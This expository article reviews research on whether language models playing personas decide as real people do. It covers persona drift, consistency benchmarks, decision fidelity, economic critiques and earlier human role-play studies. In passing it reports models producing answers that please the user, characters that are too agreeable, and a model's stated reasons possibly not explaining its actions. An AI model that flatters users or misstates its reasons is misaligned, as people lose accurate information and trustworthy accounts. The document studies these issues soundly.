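# Role-Playing Fidelity and Human Simulation: Whether a Language Model in Character Decides as People Do

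## Staying in character and simulating a person

A large language model can play a person when given a description of one, such as a retired teacher or a mother hoping to see her son married. It then replies as that character for the rest of the conversation. Social scientists use these characters in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects, and software companies use them as practice customers for other AI systems. Both uses depend on the character choosing roughly as a real person like that would.

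*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, using sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service where parents shop on behalf of their adult children. Chen gave a model a real parent's profile and conversation up to a certain point, then had it write the next message. In one case the real parent wrote "Thanks teacher", a polite way to end the conversation, while the simulated parent said the service was a bit pricey and asked for a discount. In another, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated one asked the price. Both simulated replies are in character, since a parent in that position might well haggle, but the real parents didn't haggle and never bought. Chen calls the missing quality decision fidelity, which is agreement between simulated and real people in how they move towards or away from a choice, given the same history.

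Role-play fidelity is how consistent a model's words are with its character. Human simulation is the use of a model to stand in for a person or a population, with the intent that conclusions about the model also apply to the people. The simulated parents did well on role-play fidelity but failed as a human simulation.

### From predicting text to playing a part

A language model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the odds. Formally, the model is a conditional probability distribution, $P(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$, and everything before the next token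 is its context.

A persona prompt is text added to the model's context that describes whom it should play, in anything from a few demographic facts to a long interview. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person, as a series of sentences about the speaker's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and had the model continue the text. The prompt changes the probabilities of the next word without changing the network.

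Developers first train a language model purely to predict text, which produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why a base model can already produce characters. To plausibly continue a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job, the model has to represent what each character wants and knows. Developers then post-train the model, reinforcing replies they find helpful and accurate and discouraging harmful ones, until it writes by default as one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think chatbot users mostly interact with this character, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

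A persona prompt for a commercial chatbot therefore asks for one character on top of another. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence on what moves a model between them. The study tracked how strongly a model was acting as its default Assistant after each user message, and the latest message mattered most. How-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the Assistant in place, while emotional disclosures and requests to write in somebody's voice pulled the model away from it. (Whether post-training makes models less human-like overall is a separate question, on which large records of psychology experiments now bear.)

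### Four kinds of agreement, and the process behind them

Suppose the matchmaking service simulates a thousand parents. The simulation could match real parents in four ways. Its messages could read like theirs. It could predict an individual's choice, such as whether a mother with a given profile declines. It could reproduce the mix of buying, stalling and refusing across the group. Or it could reproduce their response to a changed condition, so that when the price doubles, as many simulated parents drop out as real ones. The change in outcome from altering one condition and holding the rest fixed is called a treatment effect. For a company thinking of doubling its price, reproducing that effect is the only one of the four that matters much.

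Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A simulation can match the overall purchase rate but have the wrong parents buying. For similar reasons, *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) divides the spread of choices further, into marginal, association and transfer fidelity. Marginal fidelity compares the human and simulated distributions of each trait or answer using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. Association fidelity compares the correlations among those traits and answers. Transfer fidelity concerns whether a trait predicts an outcome as strongly in the simulated population as in the human one. A link counts as transferring only if the difference between the human and simulated slopes is statistically compatible with zero and the simulated slope clearly has the same sign as the human one. Without the second condition, a simulation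 could pass just because its results were too noisy to show a difference.

All of this is behavioural fit, meaning that simulated and human actions or answers agree, regardless of what produced them. The decision process is whatever turns a person's situation, beliefs, goals and limits into a choice. One commuter takes the 8:10 train because she has compared the timetables, another because he always has. They make the same choice every morning, but their choices diverge when the operator moves the train to 8:25.

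Human decision-making has some features that a model in character may or may not share. One is that people's preferences are fairly stable. A man who dislikes crowds picks the quiet restaurant on Friday and the early film on Sunday without being reminded. Behaviour can still vary a good deal while preferences stay stable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has a single persona on this definition, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour.

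People also make decisions with limited memory, attention, knowledge and reasoning depth, which is usually called bounded rationality. Someone choosing a phone contract reads three or four offers, forgets the details of the first and settles for one that looks good enough. A model with forty contracts in its context can access all of them, so it would have to imitate forgetting to simulate that person.

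The incentives also differed. The parents in Chen's data chose whether to spend real money, while the simulated parents had none to lose. It is easier to say you'd pay extra for free-range eggs than to do so at the till.

### How the practice began

Early studies aimed to show that a language model could simulate people at all, and each chose its own standard of success. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to study American politics. They built "silicon samples" by turning the background of each real participant in a national survey into a persona prompt and collecting the model's answers. Using the survey's backgrounds corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet aren't a representative sample of voters. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a background, the model supplies $P(V \mid B)$ and the survey supplies $P(B)$, so the estimate depends on how accurately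 the model predicts the votes of people with a given background.

To simulate human samples, a model needs what "Out of One, Many" calls algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in the model mirror those in human groups. The paper proposes four criteria for it.

- **Social science Turing test:** readers can't tell the model's responses from human ones.
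- **Backward continuity:** readers can infer from a response key facts about the speaker in the prompt.
- **Forward continuity:** the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** ideas, demographics and behaviour hang together as they do in human data.

For the Turing test, Argyle and colleagues recruited 2,873 people to judge lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Four words give a judge little evidence, but the result was striking for its time. Of the four criteria, only pattern correspondence covers behaviour, and none covers the response to changed conditions. Argyle and colleagues also said that they aimed to simulate groups, and that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

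In economics, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed treating a model as *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to the rational *Homo economicus* of economic theory. The researcher gives the model money, information and preferences, puts it in a scenario and observes what it does. One scenario comes from a 1986 survey in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices, from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. As one would expect of people, the simulated respondents rated larger increases as less fair, and those on the right objected less.

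The spread of the answers, however, seems too narrow. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical, and 100 human conservatives would be unlikely to agree so completely on the shovel question. Horton and colleagues compare the method to economic theory, as a cheap way to find out which experiments are worth running, and say that the results still need confirmation from human subjects.

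*Generative Agents* (2023) brought wide attention to simulated people. It ran twenty-five characters for two days in a small virtual town and gave each one a store of memories, periodic reflections on those memories, and plans. Without plans, a character could choose actions that were plausible individually but not in sequence. When asked at each moment what he would do next, a character called Klaus had lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one.

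The researchers measured believability. They interviewed the characters, and 100 people ranked the answers from five sources: the full system, three versions with parts of its memory switched off, and human crowdworkers who had watched a replay of a character's life and then answered in its voice. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming. The full system scored 29.89 and the crowdworkers 22.95. The version with no memory at all scored 21.21, which was not significantly different from the crowdworkers. The full system was therefore more believable than the crowdworkers when answering as an invented character. The study could not test whether it also decided as that character would, because the characters had no real counterparts to compare it with. The researchers did notice that the characters were too cooperative in their choices,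 and suspected that post-training was the cause. Isabella, who was planning a Valentine's Day party, rarely turned down a suggestion, even when it didn't suit her, and eventually said she was interested in English literature.

A month later, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue agent is better described as playing a role than as having beliefs or intentions. They qualified the metaphor by comparing the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part in advance. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows that range as the conversation continues.

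Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a model that has agreed to "think of an object" may not have picked one, and may only be giving answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the model regenerate its reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easy to fix, for instance by letting the system write the object down in a hidden monologue. Without a step like this, a consistent transcript is no evidence that the model had an object in mind from the start. This view also suggests that models slip out of character because the persona prompt is short and, as the conversation grows, later text can extend or overwrite the original description.

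### Measuring whether a model stays in character

Most of the scores in this field concern consistency. In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) screened 1,676 papers on role-playing agents from 2021 to 2024, reviewed 122 of them and sorted their measures into seven kinds. Two of these are internal consistency (how well a character's behaviour fits its traits) and external alignment (how well it fits real human behaviour or some other outside truth). The survey also lists the three most common task-related measures for each of seven types of task. External alignment is among them only for studies of opinion dynamics. It is missing for simulated individuals and decision-making, where it would matter most.

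In an early consistency benchmark, *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ten models long profiles of 65 television characters and asked multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.77. On questions about relationships, it got 97% right when the profile contained the answer, but only 6% when the correct response was that the profile didn't contain it. GPT-3.5, playing Homer Simpson, claimed to be a Christian, though nothing in the profile supported this. Homer does go to church in the series, so the model may have learned about his religion in training. Any persona prompt leaves out most of a person, and the model fills the gaps from its training.

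In conversation, the usual method is to have a judge read each line. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a second language model for this. Let $J(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge finds $y$ consistent with $x$, and 0 if not. For a persona prompt $P$ and a character's lines $r_1, \ldots, r_T$, two of their three scores are

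$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona. Line-to-line consistency is stricter about contradiction because a line scores zero if it clashes with any earlier line. For the third score, the judge uses the conversation so far to answer questions about the character, and the score is the share of answers that match those in the prompt.

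Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small open models as a student, a patient in counselling and a chat partner. Line-to-line consistency was 0.9 or better in seven of the nine combinations of model and role, but prompt-to-line consistency reached that level in only one. The models seldom contradicted themselves, but they drifted from the persona in the prompt. Simulated patients with depression tended to cheer up after a turn or two.

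Abdulhai and colleagues used multi-turn reinforcement learning to reduce the inconsistency. They trained the model on whole conversations, with a reward for each line that the judge rated as consistent with the persona. Prompt-to-line consistency rose over the untrained model by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. They summarize these results as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%. The judge was reasonably reliable. It agreed with human raters in 77% or 80% of cases, depending on which of the paper's two tallies is used, while the raters agreed with each other in 69% or 73%. It was least reliable on the question-and-answer score for casual chat, where it agreed with humans only half the time.

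Newer and much larger models still drift out of character. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Four model judges rated the symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end, when the students showed few symptoms. Interventions slowed the later decline, but none stopped it. Repeating the whole persona prompt during the conversation slowed it by 35–38%, and a short reminder by 22–27%. The best method, in which another model identified which symptoms had faded and wrote specific instructions, slowed it by 87%.

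The four judges agreed almost perfectly, but they were the same four models that played the students, and the target was the character's own score after four turns. A student whose score stayed at 27 would have been a stable character, but not necessarily an accurate portrait of a teenager with ADHD.

That difference applies to all these scores. *Beyond Recall* (2026) notes that on PersonaGym, a widely known test of persona consistency, a system can keep a voice without ever predicting the person's decisions, or predict them well even as its voice changes. Consistency can even make a simulation less realistic. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats a persona as fixed and may penalise a justified change of mind. Patients, for example, do sometimes get better. Such a judge might well also mark down a parent who is described as eager to find a match but then writes "Busy"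 and disappears, even though real parents did this.

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores what a character does instead of what it says. It places a trait, such as veganism, among hundreds of other details in a profile, then gives the character a task that doesn't mention the trait. In one task, the model orders a meal from a mock restaurant site, and a program checks the cart for meat. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks, so current models can often act on an unmentioned trait.

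Language models stay in character less reliably when the setting changes. Huang and colleagues gave six OpenAI models the same 140 errands as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of the errands in each setting, but only 64.3% in all four. The weakest model passed 37.9% in all four. Some of the desktop failures probably reflect trouble with clicking the right button. The chat failures are more relevant to staying in character, because a scripted partner tries to change the character's mind. For the typical model, adherence to the character's tastes in sport fell from 66.7% on questionnaires to 34.4% in chat, though adherence to its values and attitudes to risk held up.

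Even here, a character is scored against its profile, and it gets full marks if its trait settles every choice. That suits veganism, which is close to a rule, but not a taste for football, since people who like football sometimes watch tennis. The profiles are synthetic, so there is no record of how often the person described would have watched tennis.

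## Why a convincing transcript leaves the decision process open

A record of what the real person watched would show whether a character chooses tennis as often as he does, but not whether the two choose it for the same reasons. They could arrive at the same choice by different processes, like the two commuters on the 8:10 train. Systems theorists call this equifinality.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, take an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. A slide rule, a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, multiplies numbers by adding lengths, while most people multiply digit by digit. Both methods give 6 for 2 × 3, and a list of such answers doesn't show which method produced them. But for 3,487 × 2,916, the slide rule gives about three digits of the product, while a person with pencil and paper either gets all eight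 or makes a carrying error.

A transcript has the same limitation. It records what a character said and did in the conditions that happened to arise. However lifelike it is, a reader can't tell from it what the character would do in other conditions, and more transcripts from the same conditions don't help. Transcripts from changed conditions do, because each one rules out some of the candidate processes. (The problem is older than language models, and already applied to PARRY, a program from the 1970s that imitated a paranoid patient.)

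### Two ways to refuse the same offer

Suppose a matchmaking service offers a $1,000 package to two groups of 100 parents. In each group 70 parents refuse, and all of them write "No, thank you". In the first group everyone trusts the service, but the refusers find the package too expensive. Thirty of them would pay $700, and the other 40 wouldn't. In the second group the refusers could afford the package, but they expect the service to take their money and introduce nobody. The service then cuts the price to $700.

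| | Refusal over price | Refusal over distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers at $1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Buyers at $700 | 60 | 30 |
| Revenue at $1,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Revenue at $700 | $42,000 | $21,000 |

The discount raises revenue by 40% in one group and lowers it by 30% in the other. A money-back guarantee might well do the reverse, persuading the distrustful parents to buy without changing what the others do.

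Real groups contain a mixture of both kinds of refuser. If a share $s$ of the refusers are like those in the first group and the rest are like those in the second, the discount takes the number of buyers from 30 to $30 + 30s$. At $1,000, 70 parents refuse whatever $s$ is, so no amount of data collected at that price can reveal $s$. One trial at $700 would reveal it. For example, if 45 parents bought, $s$ would be one half.

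The same goes for a simulation that a company has tuned until 70% of its characters refuse. It could contain either group, or any mixture of them. Asking the refusers for their reasons would help only if they gave the real ones, and a parent who distrusts a salesman may find it politer to complain about the price. (Whether a model's stated reasons explain its actions is a separate problem.)

### Where a match can break down

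*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument in two short proofs. They start from "Coleman's boat", the sociologist James Coleman's scheme for explaining how a social condition affects a group. The condition shapes each person's circumstances, beliefs and goals, which lead the person to act. As people react to one another, their actions combine into a result for the group. The proofs assume that the model gets the beliefs and goals right, and show that the group result can still be wrong.

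Let $q$ stand for humans or models, and let $m$ be 0 in the control condition and 1 in the treatment condition. If $Q_q(z \mid m)$ is the distribution of people's circumstances, beliefs and goals $z$, and $\rho_q(a \mid z, m)$ is the rule that turns them into an action $a$, then

$$P_q(a \mid m) = \sum_z \rho_q(a \mid z, m)\, Q_q(z \mid m).$$

The first proposition is that matching $Q$ doesn't guarantee matching actions, because $\rho$ may differ. The proof uses an example in which people and the model have the same probability of believing that cooperation is worthwhile, 1/4 in the control condition and 3/4 in the treatment condition. People cooperate only when they believe this, but the model always cooperates, as one trained to be agreeable might. The treatment therefore raises human cooperation from 1/4 to 3/4, an effect of 1/2, while the model's cooperation stays at 1, an effect of 0.

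Comparing the two cooperation rates would reveal that mismatch. The second proposition covers a case where the rates agree. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and they succeed if their second choices match. Player 1 always repeats his first choice. In the control condition, player 2 can't see player 1's first choice and repeats her own, so they succeed half the time. In the treatment condition, she sees it before choosing again. A human player 2 copies it, so the pair always succeeds, while the model in her place picks the opposite, so the pair always fails.

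In both rounds and both conditions, each player chooses 1 exactly half the time, whether player 2 is a human or a model. But disclosing the information has an effect of +1/2 with the human and −1/2 with the model. The individual frequencies don't show this difference because they leave out how one player's choice depends on the other's.

Complete transcripts would reveal the difference only in the treatment condition. In the control condition, the human and the model follow the same rule, so even complete transcripts would look the same.

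### Reproducing the results of thirty experiments

The proofs show that such failures are possible. To test whether they happen in practice, Zheng and colleagues built REFLEX, a benchmark of 30 simulated experiments based on classic human studies. Most involve small groups, such as eight characters sharing a resource over eight rounds. Each character has the age, education and personality scores of a real survey respondent. It sees only what a participant in its position would see, and it acts by, for example, contributing, voting or punishing. Each experiment has two versions that differ in one factor, such as whether players can punish each other. In a separate task called knowledge judgment, the model reads a description of the experiment and predicts the direction of the effect without simulating anybody.

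Both tasks use a net directional score from −1 to 1, which is the share of results in the same direction as the human study minus the share in the opposite direction. Results with no difference between conditions count toward neither share. The best of eight models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it judged the effects and 0.453 when it simulated them. Its simulations matched the human direction 66.0% of the time and reversed it 20.7% of the time. All eight models scored 0.37 to 0.51 higher when judging than when simulating.

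In one experiment, which closely resembles the first proposition, twelve readers vote in turn on a comment about extending library hours during exams. In the human study, an initial upvote attracted more upvotes. The models generally contained this information, but in the simulation every reader upvoted the comment whether its starting score was −1, 0 or +1.

Another example involves interaction between characters. If they act as people do, a new behaviour should spread further in a tightly clustered network, where characters hear about it from several contacts, than in a random one. In one run, however, 4 of 14 characters adopted the behaviour in the clustered network and 7 of 14 did in the random one. Half of the characters who heard about it adopted it in each network. All 14 heard about it in the random network, but only 8 did in the clustered one, because the characters linking one cluster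 to the next declined to adopt it.

When Zheng and colleagues put GLM-5.3's own prediction of the answer into the characters' context, the simulation score rose only to 0.520, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Rewording the instruction that assigned the roles had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593 across paraphrases. A company that tried only one wording could easily misjudge what its simulation can do.

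The comparison between judging and simulating is weaker than it looks. In 27 of the 30 experiments the expected effect is positive, so a forecaster who always answered "positive" would score 0.80. Only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The high judgment scores may therefore partly reflect a habit of predicting positive effects, which wouldn't help a model that has to act out the experiment. The simulation score of 0.453 is more informative on its own, though even a faithful simulation might score below 1, since small groups of real people wouldn't reproduce a classic result every time.

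A score for direction also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the matchmaking example, a simulation in which the discount wins one extra buyer would get the same mark as one in which it wins the correct 30, and the service would lose money by relying on the first. A simulation can also get the direction right without reproducing the process by which people decide. Zheng and colleagues show this in a check on whether the experiments were solvable. They told GLM-5.3 how the environments worked and had it write fixed rules for the participants to follow. The rules had no character behind them, yet they did far better than the role-players. They scored 0.853 and, averaged over five runs, matched the human direction in all 30 experiments.

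Zheng and colleagues offer evidence that errors build up from step to step. They sorted the experiments into four levels by the length of the causal chain from treatment to outcome, from the first, where a single action settles the outcome, to the fourth, where it depends on strategic expectations, on combining what many people know, or on knowledge passed down over generations. Each extra level was associated with a drop of about half a standard deviation in the effect, measured in the direction of the human result. The association held only in runs where the model had judged the direction correctly, which is consistent with the errors having a cause other than missing knowledge.

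The association is loose, though. Averaged over the eight models, the first-level library comment scored 0, while one fourth-level experiment, on groups solving problems with intermittent contact, scored a perfect 1. Zheng and colleagues assigned the levels by hand, and experiments with long chains differ from the others in more than length. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate errors in choosing actions from errors in how actions combine. Separating them would require the full histories of the original participants under both conditions.

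### Why prediction might be enough

A company that only wants to know how many parents will buy may not care why they do. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the classic defence of this attitude, Friedman (1953) argued that the way to test a theory is to compare its predictions with experience, and that it is a mistake to ask whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, the hypothesis that leaves grow around a tree as if each had worked out where it would get the most sun predicts well, although leaves don't calculate. So does the hypothesis that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the equations of motion, although the player may say he just figures it out. Friedman thought a good theory is bound to be unrealistic in this sense, because it explains a lot by leaving most things out.

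On this view, a simulated parent only has to leave when a distrustful parent would, and doesn't have to distrust anyone. There is also a practical argument for it. Researchers can count people's choices, but nobody can observe the human decision process directly, so a test that compared processes would give them little to compare the model with.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the corresponding case for language models. They identify five problems with simulations, which are too little diversity, biased portrayals of particular groups, a tendency to produce answers that please the user, "alienness" (human-like output from processes unlike a human's) and poor generalization to new settings. They consider all five tractable. For instance, including long interviews in the prompt can restore some diversity, and further training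 on social science data can undo some effects of assistant training.

Their strongest evidence is a 2024 test by Hewitt and colleagues covering 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjusting for measurement error, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects. Laypeople predicted 84%, and experts, where their forecasts were available, did about as well as GPT-4. The figures for earlier models were −9% and 25% for two versions of GPT-3, and 82% for GPT-3.5. These are effects of interventions, which is what the matchmaking service would need to know.

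Anthis and colleagues also give reasons to expect alienness to shrink. Human minds and AI systems both face pressure to model the world accurately and efficiently, which may push them towards similar solutions. As training data come to include purchases and movements as well as text, even a system that only fills in gaps between known cases could cover much of human behaviour. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm.

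This is a good argument for using language models as forecasters, but a weaker one for having them play characters. GPT-4's instructions in Hewitt's test were to predict how people would respond to messages, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that researchers move towards such requests and away from prompts that begin "You are a...". If prediction is all that matters, the role-play may be unnecessary. The laypeople's 84% also suggests that common sense predicts the results of these experiments fairly well, and Anthis and colleagues point out that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the results people found hard to predict.

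### When the policy changes

Friedman's defence came with the condition that a hypothesis must specify where its formula works, which has to be learned from experience. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, though the air pressure is the same. It also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. Friedman conceded that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many do, and that the choice among them is to some extent arbitrary.

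Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed how a policy can carry a successful formula outside its range. The large economic models of the time forecast well, and Lucas said so. They took the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ includes government policy, $\varepsilon$ is random shocks and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists put in new values of $x$ and kept $\theta$ the same. But $\theta$ summarizes how people decide, which depends on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate policies.

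One of his examples concerns inflation. A seller who sees the price of his goods rise can't tell at first whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. He produces more when prices rise faster than he expected. In a simplified version, output differs from its trend by $k(\pi - \pi^e)$, where $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is expected inflation and $k$ is the strength of the response.

Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and sellers expect 2% inflation. In a year when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist who studies many such years will find that each extra point of inflation reliably brings half a point of output. A government that relies on this rule and holds inflation at 4% will hope for output 1% above trend every year, but output will return to trend once sellers expect 4%. As long as expectations stay at 2%, the data are the same whether sellers respond to all inflation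 or only to unexpected inflation.

The errors can be large. An investment tax credit pays firms part of the cost of new equipment, and economists had estimated its effect by treating each credit as permanent. Governments often intend the credit to be temporary, and a firm that expects to lose it next year has good reason to buy now. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one if firms always expected to lose it. A credit that is typically off for five years and on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect. Lucas assumed that firms adjust within a year, and he thought a more realistic delay would reduce these ratios somewhat.

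A simulated customer could fail in the same way. Suppose the matchmaking service has offered a discount once a year, and a model has learned from the service's chats that discounts bring in buyers. If the service starts discounting every month, real parents will learn to wait for the next discount, while simulated parents that follow the old pattern will keep buying at full price.

However, a language model is more flexible than Lucas's equations. If told about the monthly discounts, it might well write a parent who waits. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the critique for systems that learn to predict an economy from data. A structural model represents preferences and technology separately from the policy rule, so economists can change the rule and solve the model again. A system that has learned only the patterns under the old rule lacks the information to do this. The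 argument assumes that preferences and technology stay the same when the policy changes. A language model's parts aren't labeled as preferences or anything else, so only tests under changed conditions can show whether it resembles a structural model or a system that has learned only the old patterns.

Tests of that kind give little support to the usual shortcut of checking that simulated answers look statistically like human ones. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), Li and Ji found that this resemblance was only weakly related to how accurately treatment effects were estimated, and that improving it could make the estimates less accurate. Their explanation is that realism depends on matching the relationships between people's answers, whereas a treatment effect depends on what an intervention changes. For example, if simulated people act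 on their attitudes more consistently than real people do, the simulation will overstate how much a campaign that shifts attitudes also changes behaviour.

Lucas thought most of his critique was already implicit in Friedman's work. The two are easy to reconcile because both judge a theory by its predictions. Lucas adds that a theory's success in predicting under an old policy is poor evidence that it will predict well under a new one.

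### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes functional equivalence, where outputs match, from mechanistic equivalence, where the processes behind them match, and lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" among its fallacies. A slide rule can give the same answers as a schoolchild to simple arithmetic problems, but studying it wouldn't explain why children make mistakes.

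Outputs can show traces of the mechanism that produced them when examined closely. Studies that Anthis and colleagues review found that language models reproduced the broad patterns of human personality tests but did worse on individual questions, and that the models' traits correlated too strongly with one another. An average over the whole test would hide these differences. A simulation also doesn't have to match the human decision process at every level. A simulated parent doesn't need neurons, but if the service is considering a discount, the process behind the parent's refusals should distinguish a high price from a suspicious offer.

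Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to agent-based models, simulations in which researchers study what emerges when many agents interact. In older models of this type, programmers knew the agents' rules because they had written them. With language models, an outcome can appear for reasons nobody specified. Zhao and colleagues propose a scale of what a researcher has committed to, and illustrate it with a simulated social network.

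| Level | What the researcher supplies | On the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Characters post and reply freely |
| 1 | A defined outcome to reproduce | Opinions split into measurable clusters |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, mapped onto parts of the simulation | The feed promotes popular posts, and users favour posts they agree with |
| 3 | Evidence that could count against the hypothesis | Opinions come from a survey, and weakening the feed's promotion reduces the split |

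A level 1 simulation may be good enough for forecasting under conditions like those already observed. Zhao and colleagues argue that it can't support claims about an untried intervention, because the split might come from the persona prompts, the shape of the network or the feed, and the intervention would affect each differently. They cite a 2025 review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on believability, which is level 1 evidence. They also found that researchers often defend a claim about the group by showing that individual agents work, for instance that an agent remembers facts. The scale is better at exposing missing commitments than at judging the evidence for them, since any relevant evidence gets a simulation to level 3 and how much is enough depends on the field.

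Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, are more pessimistic about explanation. Their objection is that language-model characters have too much human detail. They compare them with the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread. If $F(t)$ is the share of people who have adopted a product by time $t$, the share adopting next is

$$f(t) = [\,p + qF(t)\,]\,[\,1 - F(t)\,],$$

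where $p$ is the pull of advertising and $q$ the pull of other people. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.15$, 1% of the population adopts in the first step and 4.25% in the step after half have adopted. If the curve rises too slowly, a researcher can change $q$ and know what the change means.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine rebuilding the model with characters such as Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. A step in the Bass model often stands for a year, so one conversation has to stand for a year of talk. If Novy and Stony chat naturally, most of what they say has nothing to do with the product. If the researcher tells them to adopt after seeing six advertisements, the conversation becomes pointless. Stony should change his mind over the decades, but not because Novy refers to a demonstration that never took place. The researcher finishes with an adoption curve and a huge amount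 of dialogue, but no equivalent of $q$ to adjust. Zeng and colleagues describe the characters as being in an "uncanny valley", too detailed to be a useful simplification and too artificial to explain real people.

This is a thought experiment, and it overstates how little a researcher can control. REFLEX runs the same characters twice with one factor changed, which is an ordinary experiment. But the characters have no parameter with a known meaning, such as the strength of imitation, so a researcher can find out that a change matters without learning why. Zeng and colleagues rate language-model agents as weak for explanation and mixed for prediction, but they don't propose giving them up. They see better uses in teaching, mock trials and other settings where the conversation itself is what matters.

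Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which researchers spent a year designing simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners doubted the predictions even when the characters behaved believably, but the simulations were useful for brainstorming. Obvious errors reminded the planners of things they knew but hadn't written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps in an evacuation. They began to trust the simulations more after the researchers tested one against a real graduation ceremony.

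## Earlier evidence from human role-players and the PARRY program

The emergency planners trusted a simulation more once they could compare it with the real event. Psychologists have made similar comparisons since the 1960s, using human role-players. Role-players already have human memory, feelings and limits, so if they choose differently from people in the real situation, the likely cause is that they are only acting.

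### Role-playing instead of deception

Many famous experiments in social psychology depended on lying to the subjects. In 1959 Stanley Schachter told one group of women students that they were about to receive painful electric shocks, and another group that the shocks would be mild, though nobody actually received a shock. He then asked whether they would rather wait alone or with others. In the frightened group 20 of 32 chose company, compared with 10 of 30 in the other group.

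Critics of deception in experiments suggested telling subjects the truth and asking them to behave as if the situation were real. In *Role Playing: An Alternative to Deception?* (1967), Greenberg tried this with Schachter's experiment and judged the results similar enough that the method looked promising.

In *Role Playing: Psychology by Consensus* (1969), Freedman objected that role-players only report what people think they would do. Stanley Milgram's work on obedience had shown a few years earlier that people can be badly wrong about that. Milgram told 40 men to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 continued to the highest level. When he described the experiment to 14 psychology students, they predicted on average that about 1% of subjects would do so.

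Willis and Willis (1970) ran the same conformity experiment on deceived subjects and on role-players. The role-players reproduced its most obvious effect but missed an interaction, which is an effect of one condition that depends on another. Schachter found another interaction, in which frightened students wanted company only if the others were waiting for the same experiment. It is easier to guess that fear makes people seek company than that the effect depends so much on who the company is. If role-players rely on guesses like these, they will tend to miss the results that researchers most need an experiment to find.

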